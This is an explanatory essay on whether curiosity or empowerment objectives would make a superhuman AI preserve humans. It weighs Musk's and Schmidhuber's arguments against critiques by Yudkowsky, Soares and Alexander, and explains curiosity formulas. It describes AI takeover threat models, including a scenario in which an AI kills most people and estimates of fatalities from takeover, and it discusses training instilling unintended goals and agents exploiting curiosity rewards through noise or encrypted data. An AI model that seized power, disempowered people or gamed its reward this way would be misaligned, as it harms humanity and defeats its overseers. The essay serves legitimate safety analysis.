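# Would curiosity or empowerment objectives lead artificial agents to preserve humans?

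## What curiosity and empowerment objectives are, and what counts as preserving humans

Researchers have proposed curiosity and empowerment as objectives for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system with a curiosity objective acts to learn about the world. A system with an empowerment objective acts to increase how much its own actions, or those of the people around it, can change what happens next. Both ideas come from work on agents that have to explore before anyone rewards them for a task. Both have since become part of the debate about whether AI systems far more capable than people would leave humanity alive.

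Elon Musk brought curiosity into that debate in July 2023, when he described the plans of his new AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as wanting a "maximally curious" AI, which he expected to be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". Others would have an AI maximise the empowerment of humans. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) builds such an objective for whole populations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, reject the curiosity plan. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI will keep people alive and well only if it cares about them at least a little. On their account, curiosity does not meet that condition. It is harder to say whether human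 empowerment does, since that objective is at least about people.

### Agents, rewards and intrinsic motivation

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) uses a very simple agent, a marker that can move forward, turn left or turn right on a grid of squares. Each action may change the state of the world, and the agent then gets a new observation and chooses again. The agent's objective is the quantity it chooses its actions to increase. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, that quantity is usually the total of its rewards, which are numbers it receives after its actions. Later rewards often count for less.

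Most rewards come from a task that somebody has set, such as the score in a video game. Intrinsic motivation is reward that the agent computes from its own learning or influence. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the contrast with a student who does his mathematics homework to get a good grade and a classmate who does hers because she finds it interesting. They class a search for food as extrinsically motivated even though hunger is an inner state, and they say the same of a child who does homework with a future job in mind. Designers can combine the two kinds of reward in a weighted sum.

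An agent can seek information without being curious in this sense. An AI that wanted only titanium cubes would still have reason to study metallurgy, and perhaps to study people, if they could get in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (If Anyone Builds It), describe this as calculating the value of information, meaning how useful a new fact would be for whatever else the agent wants. Such an agent would have no reason to keep studying people once new facts about them stopped helping with the cubes. Musk's argument depends on the agent valuing learning for its own sake.

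### What each measure rewards

"Curiosity" covers several different quantities in this research. A prediction-error reward grows with the gap between the agent's forecast of the next observation and what it then observes. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations it has seldom or never visited, however predictable they are. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018) points out that people often confuse these two. A learning-progress reward is the rate at which the agent's predictions, or its compression of past data, improve. Information gain rewards the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. Empowerment measures control rather than learning, and is defined as the most information that an actor's actions can carry into its future states.

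Mantiuk and colleagues imagine a child with two new toys. One lights up whenever the child presses a button, and the other flickers at random regardless of what the child does. An agent rewarded for prediction error would stay with the flickering toy indefinitely because it never becomes predictable. An agent rewarded for learning progress would play with the button until it learned the rule, then lose interest in both toys. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, makes the same point about a dark room and a screen of white noise, which are equally boring because neither has any regularity left to discover. An agent rewarded for empowerment would keep returning to the button as long as it worked.

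A reward for learning shrinks as the agent learns, while a reward for control can last. Anyone who expects a curious AI to keep people indefinitely must therefore assume that it will never run out of things to learn from them, or at least that it could not learn more from anything else for the same effort.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Researchers measure information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Entropy is the average number of bits that somebody needs in order to learn the value of an uncertain quantity X:

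H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die has six equally likely outcomes and an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because it always lands heads.

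Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity tells about another. Suppose a friend throws a die out of sight and reports only whether the number is even. Before the report there were six possibilities and 2.58 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards there are three, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so the report supplied exactly 1 bit. In symbols:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in X for somebody who knows Y. The measure is symmetrical. Anyone who sees the number also knows whether it is even, and that too removes 1 bit. Two dice thrown separately share no mutual information at all.

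If a person can set the die down on any face she likes, she determines the outcome, and her action can carry 2.58 bits of information into the next state of the world. If she can only throw it fairly, the outcome has the same entropy as when she chooses evenly among the six faces, but her decisions don't affect it, so the mutual information between her action and the outcome is zero. Throwing the die therefore gives her no empowerment, even though the results remain surprising.

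Heitzig and Potham also measure human power in bits, but they calculate it from the goals a person can attain instead of from mutual information. Someone who can choose between k different goals, and attain any of them for certain, has log₂ k bits of power. Halving the number of goals therefore always removes one bit, whether the number falls from two million to one million or from two to one. A person can have zero bits of power and still be alive, such as a prisoner who can bring about only one outcome.

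### Whose empowerment

The designer of an empowerment objective has to specify whose actions count. Earlier researchers mostly used empowerment as an intrinsic motivation for the agent itself, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) does. For an AI that maximises its own empowerment, people are part of the environment. They are worth keeping when they widen the AI's options, but a hindrance when they can switch it off or compete with it for resources.

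Human empowerment turns this round. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a robot that operates four doors for a person whose destination it does not know. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. The robot does best by opening two doors that lead to different places, since opening the rest adds nowhere new. It needs no guess about where the person wants to go. Under an objective like this one, killing the person is a plain loss, because the dead can reach nothing. (Strictly, human empowerment falls outside the definition of intrinsic motivation above, since the influence it measures belongs to somebody else. It shares with intrinsic motivation the absence of any set task.)

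Evidence about one objective does not carry over to the other. In a grid world with deadly lava and slippery ice, Mantiuk and colleagues found that an agent seeking its own empowerment stayed at its starting point and never died, while an agent seeking information gain explored most thoroughly and often slid into the lava. The empowerment-seeking agent avoided places where it would lose control, but it was alone on the grid, so its behavior is not evidence that it would be cautious towards people.

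### Four meanings of "preserve"

People who say that an AI would preserve humanity may mean that it would keep records of humanity, keep some humans, keep the population alive, or keep the population alive and free. An argument that succeeds for one of these outcomes may give no support to the next.

The claim that humans contain valuable information supports keeping records of that information. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival. By the end, genomes and brain scans sit in a memory bank and no free-living humans remain. Because the information has survived, an argument based only on its value gives no reason to object to this outcome.

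If the AI instead needs living people because scans leave too much out, it has a reason to keep some humans, but not necessarily any of those alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to egg production. Keeping hens is still the most efficient way people have found to make eggs, and this has led to factory farms and faster-laying breeds. An AI that valued some human trait could likewise clone the people who had the most of it and house them using as few resources as possible.

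A stronger premise, that the AI wants to observe the full variety of the human race, might protect the whole population, but it would not make people free. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander imagines a curious AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. Everyone is alive, but nobody chooses which half they join. To reach the fourth outcome, an argument has to show that people running their own lives score higher on the AI's objective than people being managed. A human empowerment objective starts with what people are able to do, which requires them to be alive. However, an AI that empowers only one user has no reason to preserve other people for their own sake.

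The outcomes also require different amounts of resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares these amounts for an AI that had seized power and wanted to expand its industry. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning software emulations of their scanned brains, might take about a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping physical humans alive, perhaps in a shelter while the oceans boil, would take more. Preserving the Earth would take more still, though probably less than a billionth. The best argument for optimism is that these fractions are so small that a very slight motive to preserve humans could be enough. But if records or a few sheltered people would satisfy that motive, it would give the AI no reason to do more.

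Estimates of survival depend on which outcomes count as survival. The guess in the Redwood Research notes is that if misaligned AIs (ones acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions) took over, about half of the people now living would die, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. People who would accept being uploaded do not count as dead in those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* from If Anyone Builds It, think it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies. Neither estimate is specific to curious AIs. Even in the more hopeful one, the survivors are disempowered, which is the third outcome at best.

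### An objective's optimum and a trained system's behaviour

Alexander makes two separate objections to Musk's plan, that it would not work and that it would be bad if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares divide their case the same way in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It. People discussing curious AI can easily confuse the two objections.

One question is which arrangement of the world would score highest, the objective's optimum, if an agent really had the objective and could rearrange the world as it liked. Researchers can work on this question without training an agent. Musk's remark about how interesting humanity is and the factory-farm comparison are both arguments of this type.

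The other question is what a trained system will actually pursue. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, not by writing a goal into it, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Alexander imagines an AI that is rewarded for acting curious, and that explores the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It would behave the same way in training whether it had acquired something like human curiosity or wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. An empty solar system would suit the second goal very well, because there would be nothing left in it to be unsure about.

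Musk's plan works only if fully optimizing the objective would keep people alive and training actually gives the AI that objective. If the objective's optimum has no living people in it, better training would make that outcome more likely. A safe objective doesn't help if training instills a different goal. The critics need only one of their two objections to hold, but they can't apply both to the same hypothetical AI, because an AI that never became curious would not put people in tanks out of curiosity.

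Designers also sometimes choose not to maximise the exact objective. Du and colleagues found empowerment too slow to compute exactly while a person was using the system, so they rewarded their assistant for a rough proxy, the spread of end states in short simulations. Heitzig and Potham's AI maximises "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the best one. Arguments about the extreme optimum apply to such systems only to the extent that they push towards it.

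## The case that a curious AI would keep humans because they are interesting

If training works and an AI far more capable than people values understanding for its own sake, Elon Musk and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, both expect it to take an interest in humans. They disagree about how long the interest would last, and Schmidhuber relies on something other than curiosity to keep people safe after that interest ends.

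### Musk's argument from 2023 to 2026

Musk presented the argument in an audio talk on Twitter at the launch of xAI. He said the company would build an artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as smart as a human, to understand the universe. According to *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023), he wanted it to be both truth-seeking and curious. He defended curiosity by saying that a superintelligence would probably find all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined less interesting than humanity.

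Nine days before the talk, OpenAI announced that nobody yet knew how to steer or control a superintelligent AI. Musk's proposal is attractive in that situation because it doesn't depend on control. If people cannot supervise something much smarter than they are, they would do well to give it a motive to spare them, and Musk thinks curiosity is that motive. In 2023 he inferred directly from humans being "more interesting than rocks" that they would be "not wiped out". He did not say how many people the AI would spare or how they would live, so this version of the argument supports only the conclusion that some humans would be kept.

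By July 2026 Elon Musk was going further, saying in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity". He said these traits mattered most for safety. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and he thought people were unlikely to be in charge five years after that. He argued that if the gap between AI and humans becomes much wider than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine humans controlling it. But he said people can try to give AI good values, so that it "cares about humanity" and wants people to be happy and prosper.

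This is where Musk moves from "interesting" to something like "kept alive and free", and there is a step missing. An AI that cares about people wants them to be happy whether or not they have anything left to teach it. An AI that is only curious wants them to be informative. Musk names caring as the goal and curiosity as the way to reach it, but he does not explain how the second produces the first. Nor is it clear that he is promising freedom. When the interviewer reminded him of his old prediction that humans would be the AI's pet Labradors at best, he answered that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures". People breed Labradors, feed them and decide where they live. As a picture of the human future, that is the population kept alive. (Musk doesn't offer even this as a certainty. He told the interviewer that the risk from AI and robots was "not zero".)

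Musk gave a fuller reason in October 2026, in the first episode of *The Builders*, a podcast by his biographer Walter Isaacson. Isaacson told Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, that he started the series to press the people building AI about its dangers. In the Chinese translation published by the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体, *马斯克最新访谈*), Musk reasons that a curious AI would support humanity because it would want to see what humans eventually become. He says it would find a humanity spread across several planets far more interesting than a universe without people.

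The 2026 argument is better than the 2023 one about asteroids. The 2023 argument was that the AI would value humanity as the most complicated object in the solar system, but a sufficiently detailed scan might capture that complexity. In the 2026 argument, the AI values what people will do next. No record of the present contains that, so such an AI has a reason to want people to stay alive and keep doing things.

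Musk also returned to the chimpanzees, noting that people leave them in their jungle habitat and don't manage their daily lives. He expects a superintelligence to treat humans in much the same way, probably because it won't care much about them. A looser Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), puts the chimpanzees in a nature reserve whose boundary humans have drawn. This version suggests less freedom for humans, since animals in a reserve may be left alone but, unlike those in an open forest, can't leave.

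In either wording, the chimpanzee comparison conflicts with the rest of the argument. Musk wants the AI to support humanity because it finds people fascinating, but also to leave them alone because it finds them unimportant. An AI eager to see how humanity turns out has a motive to protect people from disaster, and perhaps to interfere in other ways, that an AI that barely notices them would lack. The two could be reconciled if the AI behaved like a field biologist who guards wild apes against poachers and otherwise only watches. But biologists who do this usually care about the apes, or follow rules written by people who do, and curiosity alone doesn't limit how much an observer interferes.

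In the same conversation, Isaacson asked about the idea that our universe is a computer simulation. Musk replied that whoever runs simulations would presumably end the dull ones, so humanity should avoid becoming boring. If a curious AI thinks the same way, people are safe only as long as they hold its interest, which is a much weaker guarantee than a right to exist.

Truth-seeking, the other half of Musk's formula, addresses a separate danger, which he illustrated with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them. It satisfies both orders by killing the crew, since it can deliver their bodies without telling them anything. Musk concludes that developers must never force an AI to lie or to accept contradictions. This may be good advice, but an AI with no false beliefs could still have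 no use for people. Only the curiosity half gives it a reason to keep them. In December 2026, in a conversation that 虎嗅网 also translated, Musk suggested a different goal, maximising the total freedom of action of all humanity. That is much closer to an empowerment objective than to a curiosity objective.

### Schmidhuber's artificial scientists

Musk proposes curiosity as a safety measure. Schmidhuber predicts that the most capable AIs will be curious whether or not anyone chooses this for safety reasons. His measure of curiosity rewards an agent for getting better at compressing its observations. In a 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares curious AIs to babies, who learn by inventing small experiments and seeing what happens, and calls them artificial scientists. He argues that AIs that only imitate people will never become as smart as AIs that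 are free to set their own goals.

These artificial scientists would also have a reason to study people because people made them, which Musk does not mention. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will be "super interested in us and their origins", but only as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. This limit follows from his theory that curious agents are rewarded for learning progress, and he sees no reason to exempt humans from it.

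He also expects most AIs to be more interested in opportunities away from Earth. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he points out that Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and that space is friendly to well-designed robots but not to people. He expects some AIs to stay fascinated with life until they fully understand it, but most to build self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He told an interviewer in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in other superintelligent AIs, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs.

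After that, distance and a lack of conflict protect people. Schmidhuber thinks you should fear those who share your goals and have to fight you for them, so a man's worst enemy is another man. Humans are much smarter than frogs and have no wish to exterminate them. Ants have done well too, and by his estimate all the ants on Earth weigh about as much as all the people. An AI that wants sunlight and raw materials can find far more of both away from Earth, so it has little to fight humans over.

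Schmidhuber therefore predicts the fourth outcome, in which the population stays alive and free, because he expects the AIs to emigrate. Curiosity helps protect humans early on, while the AIs are still near Earth and still puzzled by life. Later it offers no protection, and it is also one of the reasons the AIs leave. When The Hindu's interviewer asked whether humans could go extinct as the Neanderthals did, he said no, but conceded that humans have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed. Human indifference did not protect those species, so it is hard to see why AI indifference would protect us, unless the AIs leave before they need anything that people depend on.

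He also expects a great variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals, competing and collaborating. The AIs that find humans fascinating would be one group among many, and people would need the others to leave them alone too. The Scientific American essay is less reassuring than the interviews. It describes human civilisation as an important step towards greater complexity in the universe, but not the last one, and says that humans will play no significant role in what comes next. Even people who uploaded their minds to keep up would have to change beyond recognition.

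Schmidhuber also does not think that curiosity makes an agent kind. Asked whether AIs could learn morals, he compared them to children, whose parents let them play, explore and be curious but punish them for burning ants with a lens. A child with a lens may well be curious about what will happen to the ant, and the rule that protects the ant comes from the parents. Schmidhuber adds that nobody can prove the lesson will always hold, especially when the child is smarter than the parents.

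### The premises

Without the solar system and the frogs, the argument that the two men share is short:

1. The AI values understanding for its own sake, and it has no other goal that outweighs this one.
2. Humans offer more to understand than lifeless matter does.
3. Destroying humans would destroy much of what there is to understand about them.
4. So the AI keeps humans.

The first premise is the assumption about training that this section began with. The second is very plausible as Musk states it, because he compares humanity with planets and asteroids as they are now. But an AI that can take planets apart can also turn them into something else, so humans would have to be more interesting than whatever it could build. Schmidhuber's time limit applies here too. The third premise is true of living humans only if records of them would leave something out.

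Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the AI would keep some humans. Musk's October remark about wanting to see what humans become suggests that a large, free population would teach the AI more than a managed sample, but he doesn't argue for this.

### A stronger version

The argument is much stronger if it is based on three specific facts about humans rather than on how interesting they are in general.

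Humans are the only known civilisation that builds AI. An AI could destroy an asteroid and still study many others like it, but it would have only humans to study if it wanted to learn how intelligent life comes to create AI, or what to expect from civilisations elsewhere in the universe. Scientists do not normally destroy their only specimen. This strengthens Schmidhuber's remark about origins by explaining why an AI might value humans above other equally complicated objects.

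Humans also keep producing new things. An AI that had scanned every brain and every book in 1800 would have found no jazz, quantum mechanics or computers. This is the best available reply to the worry that a reward for learning will eventually run out, because humans keep creating more for the AI to learn. The argument also favours a large population over a small one. A few dozen people in a shelter might preserve the species, but most of what people produced in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries took millions of them working on different things.

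Finally, extinction can't be undone, so an AI that destroys humans can't study them if it later thinks of a new question. If it keeps them and finds them dull, it can still change its mind. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its option value, and here it could outweigh the resources needed to preserve humans. The Redwood Research estimate was that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. If what the AI learns is proportional to the resources it uses, keeping the Earth would reduce the total it could ever learn by less than a billionth. A one-in-a-million chance that living humans will someday supply a thousandth of that total has an expected value of a billionth of it, which is enough to make up for the loss. The AI therefore only has to be slightly unsure that humans are uninteresting, and it would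 be least sure early on, when it had only just gained the power to destroy them.

The arithmetic assumes that nothing requiring fewer resources, such as frozen embryos or a small colony, would keep the option open. If something would, option value alone justifies keeping only records or some humans, and the argument for keeping a large population depends on the new things it produces.

Curiosity could also give an AI a reason to leave people free. Interfering with people changes what they do, so an AI that wanted to know what a civilisation does when left to itself would spoil its only example by managing it. But the same reason would count against helping people. Plagues and wars are part of what an unmanaged civilisation goes through, and an observer that cared only about undisturbed data would not stop them unless everyone was about to die.

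## How curiosity is measured, and what each measure rewards

Musk claims that humanity is more interesting than an asteroid, but he doesn't specify to whom. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) treat interest as depending on both the object and what the observer already knows, so the same person could interest one AI but not another. How interesting a curious AI would find people depends on the formula that turns its observations into reward.

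Researchers mostly use four kinds of formula to measure curiosity. We can compare them by imagining an agent in a room with a rock, a coin it knows is fair, a bent coin whose bias it doesn't know, and a person willing to talk.

### Prediction error

The simplest measure pays the agent for being wrong:

r = ‖x̂ − x‖²

Here x̂ is the agent's forecast of its next observation and x is what it then observes. Both are lists of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The double bars with the square mean that the agent squares each difference and adds up the results. An agent that forecasts probabilities can instead use its surprise, −log₂ p(x), measured in bits.

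The rock gives the agent almost no reward because it behaves as the agent expects. The fair coin gives 1 bit on every flip forever, because the agent can never predict it better than chance. The bent coin's average reward falls as the agent learns its bias, but never below the coin's entropy, which is 0.47 bits if it lands heads nine times in ten.

An agent rewarded for surprise gets a lot of reward from a person at first, when nearly everything they do is unexpected. After long study, it gets reward only from what it still can't predict, which to this agent is no different from noise. A screen of real noise would give it far more reward than any conversation, because a million random black-or-white pixels supply a million bits of surprise per picture. Without such a screen, the agent could still get more surprise from people by making their lives more chaotic.

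In 1990, Schmidhuber built his first curious agents, which were rewarded for prediction error. He later conceded that this design optimistically assumed the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. The assumption fails when the data are random or the predictor is too weak to learn them. An AI too simple to understand people would keep being rewarded for observing them, but only because it couldn't learn to predict them, as with static.

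Later designers tried to keep the formula and filter out the noise. Deepak Pathak and colleagues did so in 2017 with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which has three parts. An encoder turns each observation s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s). An inverse model compares the features before and after an action and tries to work out which action the agent took. Training these two parts together keeps whatever helps to identify the action and lets the rest drop out. A forward model then forecasts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

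r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The constant η sets the size of the reward. Suppose the agent can press a button that flips the fair coin. To tell whether it pressed the button, the inverse model needs to notice that the coin moved, but not which side came up. The features can therefore leave out heads and tails, and the coin stops paying. (The filter can still fail if the agent controls the source of the noise.)

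The same filter keeps people who answer the agent in its features, because their answers help to show what the agent said. It could completely remove people who ignore the agent, however rich their lives are.

Random Network Distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2018, has a similar formula but does not forecast the future:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

One measure of curiosity uses two networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change. The second, f̂, trains to reproduce f's output for every observation the agent meets, and the agent's reward is f̂'s error. This error is small for familiar observations and large for strange ones, so in practice it measures novelty. A fair coin's flips are unpredictable, but the coin has only two faces, so once f̂ has trained on both often enough, watching more flips brings no reward.

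### Novelty bonuses

A common count-based novelty bonus is

r = β/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to situation s and β sets the scale. The hundredth visit pays a tenth as much as the first, and the ten-thousandth pays a hundredth as much. On this measure both coins become dull at about the same speed, and so does the rock.

Exact counts are useless when situations hardly ever repeat, as with camera pictures. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts. Their agent has a model that gives each observation a probability. Call that probability ρ before the model learns from the observation and ρ′ afterwards. The pseudo-count is then

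N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If something has appeared 3 times in 10, ρ is 3/10. After it appears again, ρ′ is 4/11, and the formula recovers the original count of exactly 3. After a picture appears, the model also raises the probability of similar pictures, so the agent can treat a picture it has never seen as partly familiar.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that if there are more possible objects than the agent can ever meet, the measure depends completely on which ones the agent treats as similar. An agent that treats every conversation as "talking to a human" will stop being rewarded for conversations within days. An agent that counts each exact sequence of words as a new situation will always be rewarded for talking to people. But it will also keep being rewarded for flipping the fair coin if it counts each sequence of flips in the same way, because twenty flips already have more than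 a million possible sequences.

Novelty is an even worse protection for people. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that an agent which spreads its visits as widely as possible meets every reachable object equally often. Very few of the possible arrangements of a person's atoms form a living person, so an agent that counted arrangements of atoms and could rearrange matter at will would spend almost none of its time with living people. By leaving a person intact, it would miss a great many situations it has never visited.

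### Information gain

Information gain pays the agent for changing its mind. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis θ about the world, makes an observation x and updates. Its reward is the distance between its beliefs after and before, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

r = Σ p(θ|x) log₂ [p(θ|x)/p(θ)]

Suppose an agent observes flips of a coin chosen at random from two, one fair and one with two heads. If the first flip is tails, the agent learns that the coin is fair and gains 1 bit of information. If the flip is heads, the probability of the two-headed coin rises only from one half to two thirds, and the agent gains 0.08 bits. Averaged over the possible observations, this reward is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the observation.

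Schmidhuber and two colleagues used this reward in 1995. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi later called it Bayesian surprise, and Schmidhuber reports that it explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier approaches did. VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, brought it to neural networks in 2016. Rein Houthooft and colleagues gave their agent a network that predicts the results of its actions, but stored each of the network's weights as a range of plausible values instead of a single number. Their agent's curiosity reward is

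r = η D[q(θ; φₜ₊₁) ‖ q(θ; φₜ)]

where D is the divergence above and q is the agent's approximate belief about the weights θ. The symbol φ here stands for the numbers that describe that belief, such as the centre and width of each range. If an observation leaves the ranges where they were, it pays nothing, however surprising it was.

The fair coin therefore gives no reward from the start. The agent cannot predict the next flip, but no result would change what it believes about the coin. The bent coin does give a reward. If the agent begins by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average rewards are as follows.

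| Flip number n | Novelty bonus, 1/√n | Surprise, fair coin (bits) | Surprise, unknown coin (bits) | Information gained about the bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.874 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.782 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.728 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.722 | 0.0007 |

The novelty column counts every flip as a visit to the same situation. The last column is the one before it minus 0.721, the average surprise that would remain for someone who already knew the bias.

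For large n, the n-th flip gives the agent about 0.72/n bits of information about the coin's bias. The agent's uncertainty about the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so doubling the number of flips narrows it by a factor of √2, a gain of log₂ √2, or half a bit. The total learned therefore grows like ½ log₂ n, and the n-th flip adds the slope of that curve, 1/(2n ln 2), or about 0.72/n. The agent learns about 4.4 bits from the first thousand flips and only about 5 more from the next 999,000. It soon has little reason to keep flipping, even though it never quite finishes learning.

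There is far more to learn about a person than about a bent coin. If describing something takes k separate numbers, and every observation bears on all of them, the n-th observation yields roughly 0.72k/n bits once n is much larger than k. Suppose describing a person takes a million numbers. After a billion observations (about 32 years at one a second), the next one yields about 0.0007 bits, the same as the thousandth flip of the bent coin. In this example, the person's complexity means the yield takes a million times as many observations to fall to that level, but it still falls.

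People also change, learn things and have children. If the numbers that describe them keep changing, the agent always has more to learn, but the same is true of much simpler things. A machine that endlessly stamps out coins, each with a new random bend, gives the agent 0.28 bits of information on the first flip of each coin. That is nearly 400 times what the agent gets from each observation of the well-studied person.

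The designer could reply that the bend of one particular coin is trivia, and that the agent should be rewarded only for learning general laws. The agent would then soon stop earning reward from the coin machine, because all its coins follow one law. But it would also stop earning reward from studying particular people once it had learned the laws of human behaviour. Nothing in the formula makes one person's character more worth knowing than one coin's bend, so the designer has to decide in advance that facts about people count for more.

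### Learning progress and why it ends in boredom

In 1991, Schmidhuber himself addressed the problem of noise by rewarding learning progress instead. He added a second network that learned to forecast changes in the predictor. Noise gave the predictor wildly varying signals but did not change it much in the long run. The second network could learn this, so the agent could learn to avoid noise.

He later restated the idea in terms of compression. A regularity in the data lets an agent store the data in fewer bits, as Newton's law of gravity does for records of falling apples. Let h be everything the agent has observed so far, p its current method of compressing it, and C the number of bits that the compressed version takes up, including the compression program itself. The reward for one step of learning is then

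r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

The first term is the size of the agent's history when compressed with the old method, and the second is its size when compressed with the new one. Both methods have to compress the same history, because otherwise the agent could earn reward by collecting data that is easier to compress.

An agent rewarded for improving its compression of data will eventually get bored with any fixed body of data, because the rewards add up to the data's starting compressed length minus its final compressed length. The final length can't fall below that of the shortest program that reproduces the data, so the total reward is limited. Once the agent has found the regularities, what remains is either known or random. A complete scan of a human being, for instance, could yield only a fixed total reward.

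New data bring reward only if they contain regularities that the agent has not yet learned. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a room of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. The agent learns to open the next unopened red box. It keeps seeking new red boxes but gets no further reward from those it has opened. If people are like red boxes, the agent will keep looking for new people and neglect the ones it understands.

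Such an agent might also ignore people at first. Schmidhuber expects patterns to be boring when their structure seems too hard to understand, which is how he explains the small audience for Schönberg's twelve-tone music. An agent that can't yet make sense of speech would get no more reward from a conversation than from static. Its interest in people would rise once it could learn from them and fall once it had learned most of what it could.

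Schmidhuber writes that the agent also loses interest in something when understanding it would take more effort than understanding something else. The agent would therefore turn from a person who still had much to teach it to anything it could learn more from with the same effort.

An agent also has to guess where progress will come from before it spends the effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber studied how well past progress predicts future progress. In their mathematical setting, the agent tries increasingly complex models of its data, and its chance of further progress depends mostly on how much complexity it has added since its last breakthrough. Under two of the three sets of starting assumptions they tried, each further bit of model complexity without a discovery roughly halves the chance of another discovery. Under the third, which penalises long computations, the chance is close to zero.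 Experiments on three simple kinds of computer supported the trend, and the size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly mattered.

An agent using this rule would give up on people after a long enough period without learning from them, even if they had been its best source for centuries. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that an agent might learn from experience that some kinds of object, such as mathematical proofs, are worth being patient with. It could perhaps learn the same about people, but only if its past experience with them supported that conclusion.

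### The encrypted-data objection

The compression formula also gives a larger reward when the agent learns the same fact later. Suppose the bent coin lands heads nine times in ten and the agent watches a million flips. If the agent updates its estimate after every flip, its rewards add up to roughly ten bits, because it stores most of the flips efficiently as soon as they arrive. If it stores every flip uncompressed and works out the bias only afterwards, the storage needed drops from a million bits to about 469,000, and the reward is about 531,000 bits.

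An agent rewarded for compression progress could exploit the reward with a box that generates a random 128-bit key, uses it to encrypt a million ones, and prints the result. Without the key, the output looks like noise, so the agent has to store all million bits. Then the box prints the key, and the agent can replace the record with the key and a short program that encrypts a million ones. Its compression progress is nearly a million bits, though it has learned only a random key. The box can then repeat the process with a new key.

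An agent can receive at most a million bits of reward for compressing a million-bit record, so the box is about as good as a source can get. People cannot match it. Schmidhuber once estimated that a brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second for 3 billion seconds, or 300 trillion bits. An agent would receive less than 300 trillion bits of reward from a record of that size, even if it understood the life perfectly, because lives are full of accidental detail that no law compresses. A box could print the same number of bits in less than a lifetime, and the agent would receive almost the full amount for compressing them.

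People have one advantage over the box. Someone who explains gravity helps the agent compress its memories of every falling apple, while the box's key only helps it compress data from the box. But there is only so much to compress in the agent's existing memories, and the box keeps adding more.

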